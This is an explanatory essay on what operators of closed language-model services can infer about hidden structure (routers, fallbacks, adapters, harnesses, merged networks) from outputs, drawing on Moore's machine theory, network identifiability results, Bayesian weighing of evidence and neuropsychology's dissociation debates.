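# Can Behaviour Reveal an AI Model's Internal Structure? What Operators Can Infer from Outside

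## What an operator can observe, and what may lie behind it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models over the internet. An operator is a person or firm that sends text to such a model and receives text back, through an app or an API (an interface for programs), without controlling the servers. An endpoint is the address or product name to which the operator sends requests, whatever runs behind it. To the operator, the model is what engineers call a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. Sellers rarely disclose those workings, so operators who want to know them have to infer them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the review *Behold Mythos!*, on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, listed their parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

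Suppose a laboratory supplier runs its customer help desk on one such endpoint. Questions about invoices and deliveries get quick, friendly, accurate answers. Answers to toxicology questions are flatter in tone and start a second or two later, and staff who check them find more mistakes. The product name on the account stays the same. The supplier concludes that a second model is answering the toxicology questions.

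That explanation may well be right. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that in Anthropic's apps, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 that touches on risky toxicology can move to the less capable Claude Opus 5, though there the user sees a notice. But several other arrangements could produce the same symptoms, and some of them involve only one model.

### How a network produces an answer

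A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set and that stay fixed while the model is in use. A network is one set of such weights that runs as a unit to produce the next token. Given all the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and a short formula turns them into probabilities:

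p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The random draw is called sampling.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring token. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. The model's weights are the same at every temperature.

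Because sampling is random, one network will often give two different answers to the same prompt, so different answers are not evidence of different models. An operator can't always turn this randomness off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for customers who use that model through Amazon's cloud, lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed.

Many current models also write out their working in reasoning tokens before the visible answer. How much they write depends on the reasoning effort setting and on the question. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 determines when and how much to think, and that the operator cannot turn thinking off. A difficult topic can therefore take longer on the same network, which is one innocent explanation the supplier could give for the delay.

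### What reaches the operator

Every operator can see the text of the model's answers, including its style, errors and refusals. Each answer is only one sample of what the model might say, so an operator learns much more by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer comes up. An operator can request up to 128 alternative answers at once through one of OpenAI's APIs, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Someone with only the app has to repeat the prompt by hand, which is slower, and the app may add its own instructions and memory to each message.

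Some APIs return the probabilities themselves, usually as log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to a token, so the 0.73 above becomes about −0.31. One request then shows how likely the alternatives were, including tokens that might appear once in a thousand draws. But OpenAI lists no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and if the chosen token is not among them, it gives −9999 instead of the real value. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on a watermarking method that depends on log-probabilities, gives 20 as a common limit among commercial APIs, and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen service. Newer models may offer none. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of OpenAI's API report an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned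 some under certain settings.

An operator can also time the wait before the first token and the pace of the tokens after it. A larger network is slower, other things being equal, but they seldom are. Prompt length, hidden reasoning, hardware and traffic from other customers all affect both measurements. Sellers also charge for priority. OpenAI, for example, offers several service tiers for the same model, and the tier that handles a request may differ from the one the operator asked for.

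Each API response normally includes the token counts used for billing. OpenAI reports prompt and completion tokens, and gives the number of reasoning tokens separately. When the reasoning text is hidden, that number can be an operator's only trace of the reasoning, and it is hard to check. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, points out that a false token count leaves no signal in the output, so an operator with ordinary access cannot detect it.

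Responses also carry labels, the most familiar being a field with the model's name. OpenAI has also offered a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the configuration of the servers changes, but now marks it as deprecated. A fallback rule hands a request to a second model when the first is blocked or unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response after a fallback names the model that answered and gives a token count for each attempt.

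Finally, the operator can ask the model what it is. The network produces its reply as it does any other, by computing likely tokens from its weights and the text it is given. It cannot inspect the servers it runs on. A line in the seller's hidden instructions can change the reply, and so can transcripts of other models in the training data.

The operator measures the text and the delay directly, but the seller reports the log-probabilities, token counts and labels. An operator who uses those reports is trusting the seller it is examining.

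### Structures that could stand behind one endpoint

At least five arrangements could produce the supplier's experience. In outline:

- One network: request → network A → answer
- One network under altered conditions: request → added prompt, changed setting or adapter → network A → answer
- A router or fallback: request → selection → network A or network B → answer
- Cooperating models: request → network A and network B → combined result → answer
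- A harness: request → program → network A → program → network A again → answer

A single network with no other components could plausibly explain the differences between answers about invoices and answers about toxicology. It may make more mistakes about toxicology because its training included far less text on that subject. Developers also train models to take care with hazardous subjects, which could make the tone flatter. Harder questions can also lead the model to reason for longer, which delays the answer.

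Under altered conditions, the same weights run on every request, but the seller changes how they are used depending on the topic. The seller might add an instruction to the prompt or lower the reasoning effort. It might also attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour without replacing the network, or apply a steering vector, a direction added to the network's internal activations to shift what it does. Anthropic planned something like this for Fable 5. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original documentation, which said that requests about building frontier language models would get less effective help through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", with no second model and no notice to the user. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. An operator who noticed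 the weaker answers and inferred that a second model was producing them would have been wrong.

Product names are a poor guide to the underlying network. A single name can cover two networks, and products with different names can share one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, describes them as having "the same underlying model weights". The two products differ in their safeguards and in who may buy them.

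A router decides which network answers a request. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) describes the usual commercial use, in which simple queries go to a small, cheap model and complex ones to a more expensive model, and the customer chooses how to weigh cost, speed and quality. The practice is widespread. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to about 400 models through one service, had 8 million users by May 2026, and OpenAI added its own router to ChatGPT with GPT-5.

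A fallback would best fit the supplier's complaint, since the second model is often weaker and the wait for the first word can include the time taken by the refused attempt. But the pattern by topic may be messier than the operator expects. Anthropic notes that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the automatic checks that trigger a switch, examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A question about delivery dates could therefore trigger a switch because of an attached safety sheet. In the apps, the conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, so that model also answers later, harmless questions.

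Cooperating models share the work on one request. One network might draft an answer and another correct it, or several might answer and another choose among the results. A single answer can then show traits of two networks. An observer who tries to sort answers into two groups, a sensible way to look for a router, may therefore find only one.

A harness is ordinary software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and further model calls. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, which are harnesses that let a model edit and run programs. The code contained five basic kinds of loop:

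- alternating between reasoning and action
- generating code, testing it and repairing it
- planning first and then carrying out the plan
- making several attempts at the whole task
- searching a tree of possible solutions

Eleven of the 13 agents combined more than one of these. The agents gave the model anywhere from no tools to 37, and they differed in whether and how they divided work among several models. So a change of loop can alter the speed, cost and quality of an answer even when the same weights still produce every token.

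Rombaut also criticises earlier studies of coding agents for comparing agents that ran on different models in different harnesses, such as one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on DeepSeek-V3. When the two behaved differently, nobody could tell whether the harness or the model was responsible. Rombaut could look for the answer in the code, and therefore left out products such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose source was not open to inspection. Operators of closed services have the same problem as the earlier studies, because they can see the behaviour but not the code. Real services also combine these arrangements, so a harness may call a router that has a fallback.

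### When does a service contain two networks?

All of this assumes that networks can be counted, but it isn't always obvious what counts as one network. A mixture of experts, for example, is a single network in which each token activates only some of the internal blocks. At each of many layers (a layer is one stage of the computation), a small component called a router scores the available blocks, or "experts", and passes the token through, say, two of eight. The experts are parts of one set of weights, although their name suggests separate models and the term "router" adds to the confusion. The experts normally train together, none of them can write a sentence alone, and the router selects again for each token at each layer.

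Chawla and Dhiman (2026) present a harder case in *LM²*, where they compiled one language model into the weights of another. The larger model, the host, was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small conversational model with 24 layers. The inner model wrote children's stories one character at a time. Chawla and Dhiman trained it separately, restricting each hidden neuron to output 1 if a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. The restriction matters because the host's number format represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly but skips some beyond that range, so sums that stay within those limits come out the same inside the host as outside it.

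They then translated the inner model into 40 extra layers, placed these in front of the host's own 24, and saved everything as one file of 18.1 gigabytes. The two components share no learned parameters. On ordinary text, the added layers contribute zero and the host behaves almost as before. Its continuation was identical to the original's on 15 of 16 test prompts. During a story, the added layers pick each character, and a flag makes the host's layers contribute zero. In the recorded tests, the merged system produced the same characters as the inner model running alone.

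A short external program uses the host to choose between the two. It prompts the host to classify each message as a story request or not, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". In a trial of 60 messages, all 30 story requests went to the inner model, as did four of the other 30, including a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

Serving this file behind an endpoint would recreate the supplier's puzzle, with stories in place of toxicology. Requests for stories would get answers in a different style and of lower quality, since the inner model loses track of its characters within a few sentences. It would be accurate to say that a second model is answering, because two training runs produced two models that share nothing. It would also be accurate to describe the service as a single network, because there is one file and, in normal operation,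 every token passes through all 64 of its layers.

Chawla and Dhiman also built a shortcut that lets the server skip the host's layers during a story. Those layers add zero then, so the server produces the same characters without them. It produces 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics card, while an earlier build that ran all the layers produced about 7. An operator could not tell which method was in use from any amount of story text, but one who knew the hardware might be able to tell from the timing.

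Counting networks therefore requires a convention. A workable one is to count two networks when the seller stores two sets of weights separately and runs them separately. By this rule, a mixture of experts is one network, and so is LM² in normal operation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one network under two names, while Opus 5.5 with a fallback to Opus 5 is two networks. An adapter may be stored separately, but it doesn't count as a second network because it cannot run without the network it modifies.

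The rule leaves some cases open. The LM² shortcut keeps all the weights in one file but runs part of them alone. Two lightly retrained copies of the same original count as two networks, though an operator might find them nearly impossible to tell apart and have little reason to care. Safety classifiers are also hard to place, because one might be a small separate model or a reading taken from inside the main one, and in either case it writes none of the answer. The rule also refers to storage and calls, which are facts about the seller's machines and may not affect the text.

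### Three separate questions

The supplier's conclusion, that a second model is answering, runs together three questions that need different evidence.

To detect a change in behaviour, an operator needs only access to the endpoint and enough repeated answers to show that two dates, or two kinds of request, differ by more than sampling would produce. This finding holds whatever the cause, but it does not identify the cause, which could be new weights, a new line in the hidden prompt or a lower reasoning effort.

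To tell which model answered, an operator needs something to compare the answers with, usually a reference sample of answers from a source known to be the genuine model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested companies that resell access to other firms' models. They used questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, where it repeatedly makes the same characteristic mistakes. Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, 7 gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the reference. This is good evidence that those endpoints were not running the advertised model, but it does not by itself identify what they were running instead. A tester can match an endpoint only to models for which a reference exists.

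Knowing which model wrote an answer does not tell an operator how the service is built. Suppose the supplier proves that Opus 5 wrote the toxicology answers. A router may have sent the questions straight to Opus 5, Opus 5.5 may have refused them first, or a harness may have called Opus 5 as one of several steps. Likewise, an operator who knows that a service has a router still does not know where it sent a given request.

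So far the supplier has established only that something changed, and only if its staff checked enough answers to rule out chance. To find out which model is answering, it could request toxicology answers from Opus 5 and other likely candidates by name and compare them with those its help desk receives. Working out how the service is designed would take more, such as varying the wording of requests to find where the behaviour switches, or checking whether token counts jump at the same place. Even a perfect record of these tests may not reveal the design, because two services built differently can give the same responses to every request an operator can send.

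## Why inputs and outputs alone do not fix internal structure

In a 1956 paper, "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (a Gedanken-experiment is a thought experiment), the American mathematician Edward Moore showed that very simple machines can be built differently and still give identical responses. His argument does not depend on language or learning, so it applies to help desks as well as to circuits.

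### Moore's black box

Moore's machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives a symbol and moves to a new state, which depends on the symbol and the old state. It then produces an output that depends only on the new state. The experimenter chooses the symbols and records the outputs, but may not look inside the machine. In a less restrictive version, the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, and can try a different sequence on each. An operator who opens many fresh conversations on one endpoint is in roughly this position.

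Suppose the laboratory supplier's help desk is a machine of this kind. It accepts a harmless question (h), a toxicology question (t) or a command to start a new conversation (n), and it replies in either a normal style (N) or a flat one (F). After a toxicology question the replies stay flat until someone starts a new conversation. Two states are enough to produce this behaviour. But suppose the seller runs the service in two data centres, east and west, and changes centre with every new conversation. Now there are four states:

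| State | Output | Next state after h | After t | After n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (east, normal) | N | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 (east, flat) | F | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (west, normal) | N | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 (west, flat) | F | 4 | 4 | 1 |

No experiment can distinguish this machine from the one with two states. States 1 and 3 show the same output, and so do states 2 and 4. From either normal state, h and n lead to a normal state and t leads to a flat one. From either flat state, h and t lead to a flat state and n leads to a normal one. So the outputs from the two data centres never differ, however long the experiment runs, and the experimenter cannot tell whether there are two centres, twelve or one. The two systems are observationally equivalent, meaning that no permitted observation can distinguish them.

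Changing one entry in the table, so that h takes state 4 to state 3, makes the western centre return to normal after a single harmless question. Starting from state 1, the sequence t, h, n, t, h now gives F, F, N, F, N instead of F, F, N, F, F. An experimenter who stopped one question earlier would have the same record from both machines. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have produced the same record but that some further experiment would tell apart from the first.

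Experiments can reveal more about a machine when there is a known limit on its number of states. If two machines have at most n states each and some experiment can tell them apart, then an experiment of at most 2n − 1 steps can do so. There are also only finitely many machines of a given size. The table above has twelve transitions with four possible destinations each, and four outputs with two possible values each, so there are 4¹² × 2⁴, or about 268 million, ways to fill it in. If the machine can always get from any state to any other, the experimenter can in principle rule out candidates until only one and its equivalents remain. Moore also proved that each such machine has a single smallest equivalent, apart from the names of the states. For the original help desk, this is the two-state version, which doesn't include the data centres.

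Even when tests could identify a system's internal structure in principle, there may be too many to run in practice. A combination lock that goes back to the start after any wrong digit needs only seven states for a six-digit combination. But someone without the combination may have to try a million sequences before the lock behaves differently from one that never opens. A service that changed models only on one exact phrase would be just as hard to expose. Operators also have no useful limit on the number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

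Unlike Moore's machines, language models also answer at random. Two language model services are equivalent if each possible answer has the same probability from both, for every request and every earlier conversation. This is stricter than requiring one matching answer to each prompt, but two services can still meet it.

### Rewriting two networks as one

The supplier suspects that its service uses a router to send each request to one of two networks, A or B. Someone could rewrite the router and both networks as a single network that gives the same answers.

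In its simplest form, each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to each result separately. To combine A and B, put their lists end to end. Then make a larger grid with A's weights in the top left corner, B's in the bottom right and zeros everywhere else:

W = [W(A), 0; 0, W(B)]

(The semicolon starts a new row.) Mathematicians call this a block-diagonal matrix. The zeros keep A's numbers from affecting B's. If A's layer multiplies a number by 2 and B's layer multiplies a number by 5, the combined layer turns the list (3, 4) into (6, 20), the same results the two layers would produce separately. If A has fewer layers than B, adding layers that copy A's numbers unchanged gives both the same number of layers.

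The router becomes a third block. It reads the request and outputs a number g, which is 1 if A should answer and 0 if B should. The remaining job is to let only one network's scores through. A common function called ReLU is enough for this: it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Let a be one of A's final scores, and let M be a number bigger than any score, positive or negative, that the networks can produce. Then

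ReLU(a − M(1 − g)) − ReLU(−a − M(1 − g))

equals a when g is 1, and 0 when g is 0. With a = 3 and M = 10, for instance, the result is 3 − 0 = 3 in the first case and 0 − 0 = 0 in the second. Applying the same gate to B's scores, with g and 1 − g swapped, and adding the two results gives the scores of whichever network the router chose. The gate needs only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers and ReLUs, so the whole thing is an ordinary network.

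This construction takes more care with real language models. Many of them rescale the whole list of numbers at each layer, which would mix A's numbers with B's, so the builder would have to rescale each block separately. This adds work but is possible in principle. Chawla and Dhiman built a similar working model, LM², which merges two models by placing one's layers in front of the other's instead of beside them.

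A seller could also add internal structure without changing the outputs. For example, a seller with one network could store an identical copy and send all toxicology questions to it. The system would then route questions by topic, but no one could tell from its answers.

A lookup table is a cruder way to match a system's behaviour. It stores the probability of every answer to each request on a finite list, and it needs no network. If the supplier has sent 10,000 prompts, a table with 10,000 rows could have produced everything the supplier has seen. But covering every ten-token prompt in the earlier example would take 10⁵⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

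### Removing a loop without changing the output

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the study of consciousness. Some theories, including integrated information theory, hold that a system is conscious only if its parts feed back on one another. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, replied that a system without feedback can reproduce the behaviour of a system with it. They concluded that such theories are either false or outside science. An operator can use the first step of this argument without taking a side on consciousness, because whether a system contains a feedback loop is a question about hidden structure, much like whether it contains a router.

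A recurrent network is one with a loop. At each step it combines its previous state with the new input:

h(t) = f(W h(t − 1) + U x(t))

Here h is the state, x is the input, and W and U are weights that stay the same from step to step. Ten layers, each with a copy of the weights, can replace a loop that runs for ten steps, with layer 1 computing step 1, layer 2 computing step 2 and so on. The result is a feedforward network, in which information only moves forward. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that every recurrent network running for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent of finite depth, although the two differ in implementation. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out integrated information theory, gives an example. Its feedforward network matches a recurrent one for at least four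 time steps, over 9⁴ (6,561) input states, by passing each past state along a chain of extra nodes.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain. For every input, the two systems give each output with exactly the same probability at the delay at which they respond. The paper proves that trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay provide no evidence about which system is inside, however many are run. When one interior unit was also recorded, with some sensor error, about 17 trials were enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four units reduced this to about four trials. An operator of a closed service cannot make such recordings.

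Making two models with different internal structures behave identically takes deliberate work, but models that behave roughly alike despite such differences seem to arise without anyone trying. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of one language model, which differed only in their random starting point. In each run, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried the answer to a particular task. The set contained one head in one run and five in another, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively.

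### Networks that outsiders can reconstruct

Several theorems show that a network's outputs can reveal its entire internal structure, down to the individual weights.

The relevant property is identifiability. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) defines a family of networks as identifiable if any two members with the same outputs for all inputs must be the same network, up to an agreed list of harmless differences. The list is necessary because some changes to a network don't affect its output. One is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections. Another, in a ReLU network, is doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, so 3·ReLU(x − 2) and 1.5·ReLU(2x − 4) are the same function.

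In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) that use the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU. If such a network has no superfluous neurons, its outputs determine its weights, apart from the order of the neurons and some changes of sign. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Charles Fefferman, 1994) extended this to networks with any number of layers.

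Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They treat the network's output as a function of complex numbers instead of real ones, so that tanh goes to infinity at certain evenly spaced points. A second layer adds more such points, which cluster around the old ones, and a third layer adds another level of clustering. They infer the number of layers from the number of levels, and the sizes of the weights from the spacing of the points.

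Among other conditions, the theorem requires every weight to be non-zero. A block-diagonal network does not meet this condition, since about half of its weights are zero if A and B are the same size. The theorem therefore excludes the network that the supplier would most need to tell apart from a router. Vlačić and Bölcskei allow any pattern of connections, as long as no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the neuron's input). However, their guarantee holds only for specially constructed activation functions. These can be arbitrarily close to tanh and many other functions, but the guarantee does not carry over to the originals. For a ReLU that levels off at 1, they show how to build infinitely many different networks, of different depths, that all output zero for every input.

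*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) came closer to a practical attack. The output of a ReLU network is like a sheet of folded paper, flat except for its creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. First-layer creases are straight, while those from later layers bend where they cross a crease from an earlier layer. A map of the creases therefore shows which layer each neuron belongs to, and the angles of the bends reveal the weights.

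Rolnick and Körding's algorithm draws the map by querying the network at points along random lines and narrowing down where the slope changes. It then fits a flat surface to the crease around each of these points and checks whether the crease follows that surface far away, as it should for a neuron in the first layer. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of two-, three- and four-layer networks very accurately. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, apart from a small fraction of the weights. Most layers in these networks had only ten neurons.

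Much of this depends on access that an operator doesn't have. The algorithm changes the input by tiny amounts and reads the output as an exact number, whereas an operator sends whole tokens and usually gets back a random sample of text. Rolnick and Körding say that the method fails when the output is noisy. It is more realistic to recover only part of the structure. With suitable log-probabilities, for example, an outsider can estimate a language model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector it computes just before it scores the possible next tokens.

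*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that if the input and every hidden layer of a fully connected ReLU network have a width of at least two, the design has some settings of the weights that the outputs determine up to reordering and rescaling. But the paper also identifies networks whose weights can vary in other ways without changing the output, even though no smaller version of the design could compute the same function. So removing superfluous neurons, which was enough to make the weights identifiable in the networks Sussmann studied, is not always enough for deep ReLU networks.

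The supplier faces a more basic difficulty that better access would not remove. All of these results assume that the network belongs to a particular family and then identify which member it is. For example, *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini, 1993) considers two continuous-time networks with feedback that use the same function in each neuron. If they behave identically as black boxes, then under mild conditions they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, apart from signs. This is consistent with the unfolding argument, because the result compares networks with feedback only to one another. The unfolding argument compares such a network with one outside that family, which needs to match its behaviour only for a limited time.

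The supplier wants to know which family its service belongs to. If it assumes a single feedforward network and applies a recovery method, the method can only return a single feedforward network or fail. Getting one back is therefore weak evidence that the service contains only one. Even a perfect recovery that revealed two unconnected blocks of weights would not show whether the seller keeps them in one file or runs them on separate machines.

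### What an exact twin would cost

Operators should probably worry less about systems with identical outputs but different internals than the constructed examples suggest, because equivalence always depends on which observations count. The two networks from He and colleagues match at one response delay, and the proof covers only experiments that read the output at that delay. An operator also sees timing, prices and failures, and systems that produce the same text can differ in all of these.

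Unless someone builds a shortcut, the merged version of A and B does the work of both networks for every token, which defeats the usual purpose of a router, saving money. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a request costs 1 unit on a small network and 10 on a large one, and that 80% of requests can go to the small one. With a router, the average cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units. The merged network costs 11 units every time, so a seller could build it but would have no obvious reason to.

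Removing loops can be far more demanding. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, doing it for a network the size of the human brain may take "supra-astronomical resources", even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. The same paper adds that the version without loops tends to stop matching the original once someone interferes with it. Faults and updates interfere with services all the time. If the machines running network B fail, a routed service might stop answering toxicology questions but still handle invoices, while a merged network would be more likely to lose both. None of this is proof, because a seller can add a delay to hide a difference in speed, or set prices unrelated to cost.

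So the supplier can give very little weight to lookup tables and deliberately disguised routers, but it can't dismiss ordinary alternatives such as a single network with an adapter, an extra instruction or a lower reasoning effort. These are cheap to run, and Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 shows that sellers consider such arrangements. They don't behave exactly like a router, but the supplier could mistake one for a router if the two look similar in the few observations it has made.

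### Weighing the evidence

Since proof is out of reach, the useful question is how far each observation should move the supplier's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if there is a router) / P(evidence if there is no router)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally probable under both designs, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For an exact twin, every observation has a ratio of 1. Under the impossibility argument, the supplier therefore keeps its starting odds for that pair of designs, and those odds may strongly favour one of them.

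The figures in the following example are all invented. Say the supplier starts with a probability of 0.3 that a router sends toxicology questions to a second network. Its staff then check enough answers to be sure that quality drops on toxicology. They put the probability of such a drop at 0.6 if there is a router. Without one they put it at 0.5, because any single network may be weak on some subjects. The new probability of a router is

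(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34

The complaint that started the whole investigation has barely changed the picture.

Now suppose the supplier tries something else instead. It attaches the same passage of text to different questions, subtracts the tokens that each question uses, and finds that the count for the passage changes when the topic is toxicology. Two networks may split text into tokens differently, so a router could cause this. The supplier puts the probability at only 0.5, because models from one company often split text the same way. A single network should split the passage the same way every time, so without a router the probability is 0.01. Then

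(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.15 / 0.157 ≈ 0.96

If there is a router, the drop in quality is slightly more likely than the changed count. But the count is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 50 compared with 1.2 for the drop, because it would be very unlikely without a router. Someone with a theory in mind can easily miss this difference, because they naturally ask whether the evidence fits the theory, and both observations fit this one well.

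Repeating the quality check doesn't help much either. In the study by He and colleagues, the odds reached 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, so a typical trial multiplied them by only about 1.2, the same ratio as the supplier's drop in quality. Those ratios could be multiplied together because each trial was a fresh observation of a part on which the two systems differed. Another thousand toxicology answers would only make the supplier more certain that quality drops, when the main doubt is about what the drop shows about the model's structure.

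The answer of 0.96 depends heavily on the figure of 0.01. The seller might add a hidden instruction to toxicology questions and include it in the token count. If the supplier thinks this likely enough to raise 0.01 to 0.2, the probability of a router falls to 0.15 / 0.29, or about 0.52. The supplier could test for this by making the passage longer, because a fixed instruction adds the same number of tokens each time, while a different way of splitting text should produce a gap that grows with the passage.

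"No router" covers every design without a router, including designs the supplier hasn't thought of, so the 0.01 has to be an average over all of them. People tend to set such figures too low because they leave out explanations nobody has thought of yet. Experimental psychologists had the same problem, which they call mimicry, when single-process models turned out to produce results that had seemed to require two processes.

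## What psychology learned from inferring separate mechanisms from behaviour

Psychologists encountered mimicry because, like the laboratory supplier, they were trying to infer a system's parts from its behaviour. Much of their evidence came from people with brain damage. If an injury takes away one ability and spares another, it is natural to conclude that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

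### Single and double dissociations

This pattern is a single dissociation, which is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run properly. Walking and running both use the knee, but running demands more of it. The supplier's complaint has the same form. Its service does well on invoices and badly on toxicology, perhaps only because toxicology is harder.

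In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described a stronger pattern, the double dissociation, which needs two patients with opposite problems. The invented scores below are percentages of words read correctly.

| | Concrete words, such as "cup" | Abstract words, such as "fact" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 85 | 40 |
| Patient 2 | 45 | 80 |

If abstract words are simply harder, damage to a single reading system could explain why patient 1 struggles with them, but not why patient 2 does better on them. Two systems could explain both patients if each has damage to a different one. Tim Shallice defended this kind of reasoning at length in a 1988 book, and many researchers came to treat a double dissociation as the best initial evidence for separate mechanisms.

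In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced double dissociations by damaging a connectionist network, a small neural network that psychologists use to simulate a mental ability. His network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Signals passed from letter units through an intermediate layer to units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". Another group, the clean-up units, exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved a roughly correct meaning closer to the exact one. Concrete words had more features, so they benefited more from the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the path from the letters.

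Plaut removed connections at random. Damage to the path from the letters mostly hurt abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mostly hurt concrete words. But damage at either place could also have the opposite effect. Two lesions of the same size, in the same set of connections, could leave one copy of the network worse at abstract words and another worse at concrete words. By the usual reasoning, a researcher comparing these two copies would have concluded that concrete and abstract words have separate systems, but the network had no such systems.

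Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no intermediate layer or clean-up units. Its letter units connected directly to its meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. Then they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. When they cut connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they cut connections among the meaning units, patients did worse on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases. The test for a dissociation was lenient because any difference between the two types of word counted, however small.

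That leniency matters because chance alone produces opposite extremes. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes another single-mechanism network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If 100 patients differ only by luck, about one should fall at least 2.3 standard deviations above the average and about one at least that far below. A researcher who publishes only those two cases will seem to have found a double dissociation. An operator who compares a service on 100 topics and reports only the two most striking ones makes the same mistake.

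The inference can also fail in a system that does have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a study that damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece, and concludes that double dissociations will typically not reveal a system's modules.

Defenders of the method had good replies. The two sets of connections in Plaut's network had come to do partly different jobs. The location of the damage affected which deficit was more common, so the frequencies were informative even though a single pair of patients was not. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used two models of spelling to argue against the idea that damage reveals little about networks with blurred boundaries. Chater denies that double dissociation is a reliable general rule for uncovering structure, but notes that even a single dissociation can count against particular models. For example,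 some patients can read familiar words but struggle with invented ones, a pattern that certain connectionist models of reading have difficulty producing.

Plaut's result seems to make a double dissociation less surprising under a single mechanism. A double dissociation is therefore weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, though it may still favour them.

### What reaction times can separate

Healthy people make few errors on easy tasks, so psychologists often measure response times instead of errors. Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method assumes that a task has stages, each of which begins when the previous one ends. The total time is then the sum of the stage times. If one change to the task slows only stage 1 and another slows only stage 2, making both changes should slow the response by the sum of the two delays.

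Suppose people see a digit and press a button. The digit may be clear or faded, and the button may be the expected one or an unfamiliar one. These times, in milliseconds, are invented:

| | Clear digit | Faded digit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected button | 400 | 450 |
| Unfamiliar button | 500 | 550 |

Fading the digit adds 50 milliseconds with either button, which is consistent with separate stages for seeing the digit and choosing the response. If the last figure were 600, fading would add 100 milliseconds with the unfamiliar button and only 50 with the expected one. That would suggest that both changes affect at least one of the same stages. In a later survey of such methods, Sternberg classes reaction time as a composite measure, meaning that several processes contribute to it, and uses the selective effects of sleep deprivation as an example.

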